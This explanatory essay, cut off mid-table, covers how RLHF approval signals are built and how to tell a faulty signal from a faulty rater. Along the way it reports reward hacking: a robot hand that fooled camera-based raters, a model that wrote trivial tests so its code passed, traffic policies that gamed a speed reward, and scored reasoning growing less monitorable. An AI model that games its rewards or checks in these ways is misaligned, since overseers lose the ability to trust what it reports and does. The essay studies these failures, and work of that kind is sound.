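# Risks from how an approval signal is built, whoever gives the approval

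## How ratings become training, and how to tell a faulty signal from a faulty rater

Many AI systems learn part of their behaviour from approval. A rater (a paid annotator, a user, an expert or another AI model) judges something the system has done. A training algorithm receives this judgement as a number or label, called the approval signal, and adjusts the system to earn better judgements.

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes it as one part of present-day "post-training", the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. The other parts are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

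A system trained on approval can go wrong because the rater is biased, hurried or fooled. It can also go wrong when the rater judges well, because of how the developer collects, scales, combines or uses the judgements. Hiring better raters does not fix this second kind of fault.

### Policy, action, reward and horizon

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that answers health questions from the public. A user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, the assistant writes an answer, and a rater judges it. In reinforcement learning terms, the assistant is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action (the answer) a probability in a given situation (the question and any earlier conversation). The same question can therefore produce different answers. The reward is the number given to the action during training, which changes the policy to raise the expected reward.

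In many problems one action affects what happens later, and the developer has to decide how much later rewards should count. The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, settles this. Training maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 three exchanges later adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the present answer's credit, and with γ = 0 it adds nothing. The horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards count. As Lambert explains, ordinary RLHF for language models removes most of this structure. One score covers the whole reply, the next question comes from a dataset regardless of what the assistant wrote, and γ is usually 1. The horizon matters again for assistants that carry on long conversations or work through tasks in many steps.

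Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score although the designer would not want it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it with two quantities. Let r\*(x, y) be the real worth of answer y to question x, which nobody observes directly, and let r̃(x, y) be the reward that training uses. The survey calls the difference, r\* − r̃, the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the policy towards answers with a high r̃ and a lower r\*. The health assistant might start writing in an authoritative tone with neat formatting, because both earn good ratings, while its medical content gets worse. Wang and colleagues argue that the same gap arises when the judge is an AI model or an answer-checking program, because each is a simplified stand-in for r\*.

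### Christiano's approval-directed agent

The idea of building a system around approval alone is older than ChatGPT. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of that essay on a website for explanatory writing, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each possible action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

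chosen action = the a that maximises E[Hugh's rating of a]

Unlike an agent that pursues an outcome, Arthur would play chess by making the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano accepts that Arthur's decisions can be no better than the less able of the two could make, but he expects mistakes to be mild. If Hugh were apathetic and rated superficially, Arthur would be lackadaisical but probably not malicious. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later and shorter version, defines the target as how good the operator would consider the action "upon reflection".

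RLHF departs from this definition in two respects. Hugh's rating is the hypothetical one he would give after hours of thought, whereas an RLHF rater gives a real judgement under ordinary working conditions. Arthur also consults a prediction of approval when he acts, while RLHF uses predicted approval during training to shape a policy that later acts without it. Both still maximise an expected rating, so the rater's scale helps determine which action is chosen.

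### From sampled answers to an updated policy

The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and has it write two or more answers to each of a set of questions. The developer must choose the questions, the version of the model, and the size of a step, which is the unit of behaviour that receives one rating. A step can be as small as a line of reasoning, as in process supervision, or as large as a conversation.

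Next comes the rating. A rater reads two answers to the ibuprofen question, say, and marks the better one. The developer has chosen the form of the rating (it could have been a score or a thumbs-up), the instructions, what the rater sees, and whether the rater judges before or after anyone knows how the advice turned out. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the usual model of this stage as y = f(H, x, ε), where feedback y depends on a human H, an example x and random noise ε. They consider this too simple, and in an appendix they propose a fuller version, which in lighter notation is

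y = f(v(x), H, c)

Here v(x) is the part of the example that the rater sees and c is the context in which the rater works. Only H represents the rater. The developer controls the view, much of the context and the format of the feedback.

The collected ratings cover a tiny share of the answers that the policy could write, so the developer fits a reward model to them: usually a language model with an altered final layer that outputs a single number. For comparisons, the standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

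P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Conversely, if raters choose A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the fitted scores will be about 1 apart. Only the difference matters, as Lambert notes, so scores of 102 and 101 would work equally well.

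Choosing this formula is the main design decision of the stage. The formula assumes that how often raters disagree about two answers reflects how much the answers differ in quality. The developer must also decide how to combine the raters' comparisons. Developers usually put them all into one dataset and fit a single set of scores, as though one slightly erratic person had made every comparison.

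Finally the developer updates the policy. It answers a batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. A small β leaves the algorithm freer to chase reward, including reward that the reward model gives by mistake (over-optimisation). The developer sets β, the length of training and the horizon, and decides how often to stop and collect new ratings on the answers that the policy now gives.

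Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach later models followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Leading models now go through many rounds of training. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, but developers still have to decide how to sample and rate responses.

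### Two tests and three kinds of fault

Two thought experiments help locate the cause of a failure, and researchers can sometimes run them as real experiments. In the first, they imagine a perfect rater, with everything else unchanged, and ask whether the failure would remain. In the second, they keep the same imperfect rater but change how the developer collects or uses the judgements, and ask whether the failure would change.

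A signal fault is a failure that remains even if every rating is accurate. Christiano's essay on Arbital gives an example. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that, as far as Arthur can tell, has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh has made no error, but the rating scale gives a fatal mistake and a needless delay the same 0.

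A different rating scale changes the decision. If a safe crossing earns an illustrative 1, a needless delay 0.9 and a collapse −100, driving is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, and waiting is worth about 0.9. Christiano also suggests that Hugh could give a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe.

A joint fault is a failure that a perfect rater would remove, but that also changes when the developer collects or uses the same rater's judgements differently. Casper and colleagues give an arithmetical example that can be applied to the health assistant. Plain answers are always worth 1 to the rater. Answers that catch a dangerous drug interaction are worth 10, but the rater notices the catch only 40% of the time and otherwise values the answer at 0. The plain answer therefore wins 60% of comparisons. Unless the reward model can tell noticed catches from missed ones, Bradley–Terry scores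 the answers that catch the interaction about 0.4 below the plain ones, and training favours plain answers. A rater who noticed every catch would fix this. Asking the same inattentive rater for scores would also fix it, because answers that catch the interaction would average 4 and plain answers 1.

A rater fault is a failure that comes from the rater's error and occurs however the developer builds the signal. Suppose a rater who enjoys flattery reads a reply that praises the user's question but gets the ibuprofen advice wrong. The rater gives it a thumbs-up, scores it above a correct but dry reply, and picks it in a comparison, so all three formats pass the error on. Researchers call the habit a model learns from such ratings sycophancy. Casper and colleagues report that RLHF can amplify sycophancy in some cases, though they leave open how far RLHF causes it.

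Of the three labels, "rater fault" is the hardest to defend, because it implies that no construction of the signal would help, and a single redesign that did help would make the failure a joint fault. It is best read as a statement about the constructions people have tried. Some failures also remain after both tests. A policy may explore too little to discover good answers under any rater and any signal. Calling that a signal fault would stretch the term, since the problem is common to reinforcement learning in general.

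The same division applies to the proxy gap. Let r_p be the reward that the same pipeline would produce from perfect ratings, with all the quantities on a common scale. Then

r\* − r̃ = (r\* − r_p) + (r_p − r̃)

The first bracket is what the construction loses even with a perfect rater. The second is the effect of the rater's errors after the construction has amplified or damped them, so it includes both joint faults and rater faults. The size of the total gap does not show which bracket accounts for it.

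### What "perfect" leaves out

A rating is perfect if it is accurate in the form the developer asked for. A perfect comparison always picks the better answer, but it doesn't show how much better that answer is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers differ by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Raters will pick the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry will treat the two improvements as equally important.

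Better raters can make this worse. The formula uses disagreement among ratings to estimate the size of the gap between two scores, and a rater who never errs produces no disagreement. If A wins every comparison, widening the gap always improves the fit, so the final gap depends on when training stops and on technical details of the fitting.

The definition also assumes that annotators are asked a clear question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that many instructions to annotators are unclear on this point. It distinguishes annotators who try to reproduce the designers' preferences, those who report on an independent standard, and those who exercise their own authority. Unclear instructions produce a mixture of all three, and a rating that accurately answers one question may be wrong as an answer to another.

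In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that some responses express no preference at all. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators were more consistent, but not necessarily right. Where a rater has no settled view, the first test has no definite result because there is no view for the rating to match.

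### How this differs from sorting by stage

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. A small fourth group covers problems that come from training the reward model and policy together. They also mark each problem as tractable if better methods within RLHF could deal with it, or fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. A developer can use this scheme to see where in the pipeline to look. It was not meant to separate the rater's errors from the developer's choices, and its categories don't match that distinction.

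| Problem | Casper and colleagues | By the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons omit the strength of a preference | Human feedback, fundamental | Signal fault |
| Raters see a robot hand only in a flat image | Human feedback, tractable | Joint fault |
| Raters favour flattery in a single reply | Human feedback, tractable | Rater fault |
| The reward model generalises badly from correct labels | Reward model, fundamental | Signal fault |
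| The policy learns a wrong goal from correct rewards | Policy, fundamental | Signal fault if other rewards would prevent it |

The survey classes the first three problems as problems with human feedback, but only the flattery calls for better raters and nothing else. In the robot case, researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, and the raters judged it from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. A rater who knew the hand's true position would have marked this down. A second camera would have helped the existing raters, and the survey proposes a similar remedy, which is to show evaluators all the information that the policy has.

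A limit classed as fundamental can still be reduced with little extra effort. Casper and colleagues class the limits of feedback formats as fundamental because richer ratings take more effort and people's scores can be poorly calibrated. But when Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay for the better of two answers, the labelers reported, anecdotally, that this took only about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better one.

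A newer taxonomy by Wang and colleagues is based on what the policy exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the judge itself, or the tools and tests around the task. Padded answers fall in the first class whether raters actually like length or the reward model learned to favor it by accident. The two tests would distinguish these cases.

### Evidence that can separate the causes

Nobody can run the first test directly on people, because no human rater is perfect, but a mathematical proof can assume a perfect rater. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) assume unlimited comparisons without noise or bias. They prove that, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some objective on which the trained model falls well short of the best attainable one. Since the proof involves no rater error, the shortfall is a signal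 fault. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in practice. It also makes the simplifying assumption that post-training only decides which of a model's existing abilities to apply to which question.

Experiments with a simulated rater are closer to practice. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a setup that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human and a smaller reward model learns to imitate it. Because the gold model's ratings count as the truth, the rater is perfect by definition, and anything that goes wrong comes from the rest of the pipeline.

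Researchers can also add errors at controlled rates. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) did this for tasks with checkable answers, replacing a share of the correct reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models (a family from the Chinese company Alibaba) tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, while other pairings of model and subject degraded at 50%. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted the comparisons used to fit reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal halved, and the reward model's score on the standard accuracy check hardly changed. The harm from a given error rate thus varies with the model and the task, and a routine check can miss it. These experiments cover only the kinds of error that the researchers built in, and simulated errors are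 tidier than human ones.

The second test builds the signal in two ways from the same judgements, or at least from the same people. Whitfill and Slocum collected willingness to pay from five labelers on more than 25,000 pairs of answers. They fitted one model to the amounts and another to the bare choices, then tested both against amounts they had held back. The model fitted to the amounts had a 55.92% smaller mean squared error. The labelers were the same, so the difference comes from what each construction keeps. But the test also measured willingness to pay, which favours the model that learned from it. The result is good evidence that bare choices lose information about the size of a preference, and weaker evidence that the stated amounts are right.

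The same people may not give the same judgements each time. When Wu secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, which suggests that people form many such preferences when they are asked. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that one rater's labels may also shift with working conditions. So if an experiment questions the same people in two formats, their ratings may change along with the format. Reusing stored ratings avoids this, but the experiment can then test only the steps after rating, which are pooling, fitting and the policy update.

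## What gets rated: the size of the step and the part of the output that is scored

A single rating can cover anything from one token (the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at a time) to a whole task, such as a software change that takes an agent hundreds of actions. A rater of the health assistant could rate the sentence about ibuprofen, the reply that contains it, or the whole conversation, which ended with the user taking a tablet.

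A score applies to everything inside its unit. Wu, Hu and colleagues explain in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) that ordinary RLHF attaches the reward model's score to the last token of the reply and gives every earlier token a reward of 0. When the discount factor γ is 1, later rewards count in full, so the score becomes part of the credit of every earlier token. If the reply scores above the average for its question, training makes all of its tokens more probable, including any wrong dosage. Training can identify which part earned the score only by comparing many replies that share some parts and differ in others, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem.

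### One mistake in ten steps

Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps, gets step 6 wrong, and still reaches the right answer. Training compares each score with the average for similar attempts and uses the difference, called the advantage. Let a good rating be worth 1 and a bad one 0, and let the averages be 0.5 for whole solutions and 0.8 for single steps. If training credits a rated step only with its own score, the advantages are:

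| Question the rater answers | Steps 1–5 | Step 6 | Steps 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Is the whole solution free of mistakes? | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Is this step right? | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

Every rating behind these numbers is accurate, yet checking the final answer encourages the mistake, and judging the whole solution discourages nine good steps along with the bad one. Both problems come from how the signal is built, and a more informative total would only partly fix them. The theoretical paper *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines outcome feedback as the sum of the true step rewards. Here that sum would be 9 out of 10, which shows that something went wrong but doesn't identify the bad step.

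Over many attempts, the average training signal that answer-checking gives a mistake is the success rate of solutions containing it minus the success rate of all solutions. Suppose the overall success rate is 50%. A mistake that lowers the chance of a right answer to 20% gets −0.3, and training gradually removes it. A mistake that makes no difference to the answer gets 0 and stays. A shortcut that raises the chance to 70%, such as recalling a memorised answer and inventing the working, gets +0.2 and becomes more common.

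### Process and outcome supervision

Outcome supervision gives feedback on the result alone, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared them on a set of grade-school math problems. For outcome supervision, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people.

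The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often, on 23.5% of problems with outcome supervision and 22.3% with process supervision. But among solutions with right final answers, 19.8% of those from the outcome-supervised model contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of those from the process-supervised model. One problem asked how many masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the false statement "there are 2 days in a day".

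The size of this difference is uncertain. The error rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if a step counts as wrong only when two raters both mark it, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough. The models also differed in more than the unit of feedback, since one learned from its own attempts and the other from human examples.

Uesato and colleagues fitted a reward model to labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained a policy on this reward model's scores instead of checking answers directly, the share of right-answer solutions containing a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Fitting the reward model therefore partly corrected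 a fault in the signal. The researchers warn that mathematics may be unusually favourable in this respect, because a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. OpenAI had people mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers fitted reward models based on GPT-4 and used them to pick the best of many candidate solutions. The process-supervised model, which was fitted to the step labels, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a sample of test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9% for this model and 63.8% for a model fitted to final answers.

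Those two models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a cleaner comparison on a smaller scale. They had the large process-supervised model label one set of solutions in two ways, step by step and with a single verdict on the whole solution. Small reward models trained on the step labels were better at choosing solutions at every amount of data. The rater and the solutions were the same, so the difference came from how much of the solution each label covered. Reward models trained on a plain check of the final answer did worse still, which the researchers attribute to solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. The experiment separates the two signal faults in the table above, since a verdict on the whole solution doesn't show where a mistake is, while a check of only the answer can miss it altogether.

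Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy on either kind of score, but Wu and colleagues did, in a test on toxic language. Their rater was Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. In one version it scored the finished text. In the other, each sentence earned the fall in the toxicity score that followed from adding it. If t₀ is the score before the first sentence and tₙ the score after the last, these rewards add up to

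(t₀ − t₁) + (t₁ − t₂) + … + (tₙ₋₁ − tₙ) = t₀ − tₙ

so a text earned the same total either way, apart from a constant. Only the placement of the reward differed. Taking the worst of four samples per prompt, average toxicity was 0.130 with one score per text and 0.081 with a score per sentence, compared with 0.192 before training. The same detector acted as rater and examiner, so its mistakes can hardly explain the gap. The texts were very short and the model was GPT-2, which was already old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

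Later work has been more cautious about training policies on step scores, which now usually come from a process reward model, a model fitted to step labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, describes process rewards as denser than outcome rewards, but harder to collect and easier to hack if badly specified. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that models of several designs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It traces this partly to the data, in which even failed solutions consist mostly of correct steps. In Lightman and colleagues' dataset, only 14.2% of solutions ended correctly, yet 73.1% of steps were correct.

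A policy can exploit such errors, so *VeriGate* (2026) warns against naively using these scores as the main reward. It is also a signal fault if the human labels were right but the fitted model generalised badly from them. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a comparison in small language models, adds that step feedback can lead to needlessly long reasoning unless something also constrains the solution as a whole.

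Combining the two kinds of feedback seems to work better. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that recentres the step scores of solutions with wrong answers, so that fluent but failed solutions no longer collect reward as a group. The scores still help to rank solutions within that group. The method brought consistent gains on several mathematics benchmarks, and further tests showed that simply adding step scores did not explain them. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses a reward model that grades the whole solution against a rubric. This model detected flawed reasoning behind right answers more accurately than a process reward model did. Finer labels can therefore train a better judge, but it may still be unwise to train a policy to maximise the sum of that judge's step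 scores.

### How large a step should be

When a large unit of output is rated as a whole, it can contain an entire exploit. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code, and rewarded it when the code passed those tests. If a rater received only the finished package and the share of tests passed, a model that wrote trivial tests would look excellent. If the rater judged the tests separately, they would have a better chance of noticing that the tests check almost nothing. Both the rater and the size of the unit are at fault when the exploit is missed, because a perfect rater would catch it in the full package and an ordinary one might catch it in a smaller unit.

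Smaller units do not guarantee this. In the actual experiment, the tests had their own rating, but it measured only whether each test was correct, not how much of the problem the tests covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning still taught the model to write trivial tests, because it credited the tests with the reward the code later earned.

Rating small units also has drawbacks. It requires more judgements from raters or more runs of the reward model, and the raters need to understand the work. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where anyone can measure a finished layout's area and power use but only an expert can judge the individual decisions.

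Rating small steps can also miss whether a plan is making progress. Early in their project, Lightman and colleagues had labelers judge alternative next steps, and the solution continued from a step marked positive, or from a neutral one if there was none. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable and correct but made hardly any progress. The labelers had judged each step accurately, so the fault was in how the signal was built. The researchers then had the model write whole solutions before anyone labeled the steps.

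The wording of the rating question matters as much as the size of the unit being rated. If a score estimates whether the steps so far are correct, a policy can do well by avoiding mistakes, whereas a score that estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer also requires the policy to make progress. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) raises the same issue for choosing between half-finished solutions, where a score for correctness so far may not reflect how likely each solution is to reach the right answer.

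The suitable unit for scoring can depend on the quality being rated. In a second experiment, on long answers to questions, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark errors in the text. The annotators often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well about which sentences contained a false or unverifiable claim. The researchers therefore scored factual accuracy sentence by sentence. They scored completeness for the whole reply, because missing information doesn't belong to any one sentence.

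This finer marking took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole replies. A reward model for completeness agreed with people on 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for one trained on overall preference. When annotators compared the resulting policies, they preferred the one trained on finer feedback 30.5% of the time and the one trained on overall preferences 24.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. The advantage is modest, and the experiment changed what annotators were asked as well as the size of the unit they rated, so it can't show how much the size contributed.

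Farquhar and colleagues, who argue for training each step only on its own reward, also give practical advice on how large a step should be. Most settings have a natural step, such as one turn of a dialogue or one request to a website. They advise shrinking it to the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and keeping it safely smaller than a step in which the system could do unacceptable damage. The step may still be long for a weak system, but it might have to be very short for one with strongly superhuman abilities, and nobody knows in advance how short. The length of the text is also a poor guide to how hard it is to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that several steps with responses from the environment in between are usually harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because each response adds new possible paths.

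### Finer actions under the same reward

The developer also decides what the policy can do inside a step. A reward that works when the policy has a few coarse actions may fail when the policy has finer ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in a traffic simulation where a policy controlled the acceleration of some of the cars. They rounded each chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed number, and made that number smaller to allow more precise driving. They trained the policy on a flawed reward and measured performance on the true goal separately. As the actions became finer, the flawed reward stayed roughly constant while performance on the true goal fell, so the training reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

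Other forms of capability had larger effects. When Pan and colleagues enlarged the policy's neural network, the flawed reward often rose while the true one fell. In one scenario, cars joined a highway from a ramp. The reward was the average speed of all cars, but the true goal was a short average commute. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Above a certain size, the policy stopped its cars on the ramp instead. The many cars already on the highway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the average commute became much longer because the cars on the ramp stayed there.

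The researchers tried nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments. Five led to worse true performance, and in four of these the behaviour shifted abruptly at some network size. In most cases the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, so a correlation check would not have given much warning. The other four did not worsen true performance. In an Atari game, for example, larger networks flew better and did well on both the flawed and true rewards.

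A program computed every reward in these simulations, so the faults came from the signal and not from rater error. The simulations are small and predate current AI agents, so they are weak evidence of how often such shifts occur now. But they show that a developer who gives a policy finer control or a larger network needs to test the reward again.

### What lies outside the scored part

An approval signal may score only part of an output. If it checks only the final answer to a problem, the working can change without affecting the score, as long as the answer stays the same. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice question about pairs of magnets, in which the model chose the right option after wrongly saying that two facing south poles attract. A reward for the answer alone would have reinforced this error.

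How often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning depends partly on how easy it is to be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) checked both answers and reasoning on a mathematics benchmark and found that one was very rarely right when the other was wrong, since bad reasoning seldom leads to the correct answer when so many answers are possible. But when models judged which of two replies was better, a task where guessing is right half the time, they often picked the right one and gave flawed reasons.

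Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, measured what happens when training rewards only such verdicts. Their judges are language models that compare two replies, list the differences, derive criteria from them and then name a winner. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of this procedure. They then continued with reinforcement learning, in one version rewarding only a correct choice of winner. On comparisons where human annotators had agreed, the results were:

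| Training | Correct verdicts | Key evidence found | Correct verdicts on wrong grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then reward for verdict and evidence | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding verdicts alone thus barely improved the verdicts and made the reasons much worse. As in the ten-step example, two judgements that name the right winner earn the same reward, so training does not favour the one with better reasons, and the judge can come to rely on a shortcut such as choosing the longer reply. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes misleading differences in style, although it rose on an easier benchmark. This is a signal fault, because the reasons would go unrewarded even if every verdict label were correct. If a developer later uses the judge to train another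 system, the judge's bad habits become rater errors in that training.

The version that rewarded evidence gave credit only when the verdict was right, in proportion to how well the stated differences and criteria matched a reference list. It needed safeguards such as a cap on how many claims could count, without which the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. The figures for evidence deserve some caution because another language model wrote the reference lists for the test. They may partly measure whether a judge reasons in the style of the examples, which would favour the versions that stay close to those examples. The loss of accuracy on RM-Bench supports the same conclusion and does not depend on the reference lists.

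Scoring a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative about what the model is doing, as Yan and Hewitt note in their review of earlier work in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). This problem comes from both the choice of what to score and the rater's limited knowledge, since a rater who knew the model's real reasons could not be misled by the written ones.

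## The rating scale: what a thumbs-up, a comparison and a score can express

After choosing what to rate, the developer has to choose a scale for the ratings. Suppose the health assistant could answer the ibuprofen question with correct advice, with an admission that it doesn't know, or with confident but wrong advice. Let the real worth of these answers be 1, 0 and −3. A perfect rater would record them like this:

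| Answer | Real worth | Binary: is it correct? | Ordinal: place in the ranking | Cardinal: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 1 | 1 | 1st | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 2nd | 0 |
| Wrong advice | −3 | 0 | 3rd | −3 |

A binary scale, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, can give a harmless answer and a dangerous one the same 0. An ordinal scale can rank the harmless answer higher, but the ranking would be the same whether the dangerous answer scored −0.1 or −1,000. A cardinal scale also records how much worse the dangerous answer is, as long as the rater can judge the difference.

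### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this persists partly because developers grade answers as right or wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average however small p is, even when the model picks a stranger's birthday at random and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

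A penalty for errors changes this. Let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the developer wants the model to have before it answers. Answering then beats abstaining if

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, one that is 75% sure would break even, and one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. The developer can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a mistake.

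This argument was mainly about benchmarks, which developers use to compare and select models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests how the scale affects a developer's choices. The researchers gave four leading models of late 2025 more than 4,000 factual questions. They then added a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent.

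The safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the researchers subtracted a point for each error, the model scored 0.52 with the safeguard and 0.43 without it. Both scoring methods used the same answers, graded as right, wrong or abstaining, and differed only in the points given for each grade.

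This doesn't show how much hallucination comes from the scale. A model may invent an answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because it gains nothing by admitting it doesn't know, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them empirically. Their theory also predicts errors before any grading. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Right-or-wrong grading is a reason such errors survive later training.

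### Training on confidence as well as correctness

Developers also use right-or-wrong grading directly as a training reward, especially for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model gives an answer and also states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

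c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. Suppose the model's answer is right half the time. If it states full confidence, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, which averages 0. If it states 0.5, its reward is 0.75 or −0.25, which averages 0.25. In general, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability p, and that average is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

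Another standard measure of forecasting error, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, doesn't work here. If it is added to the correctness reward, an answer that is right half the time earns at best 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so training would favour it. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitable bounded measure, such as the Brier score, avoids this problem.

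They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
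|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
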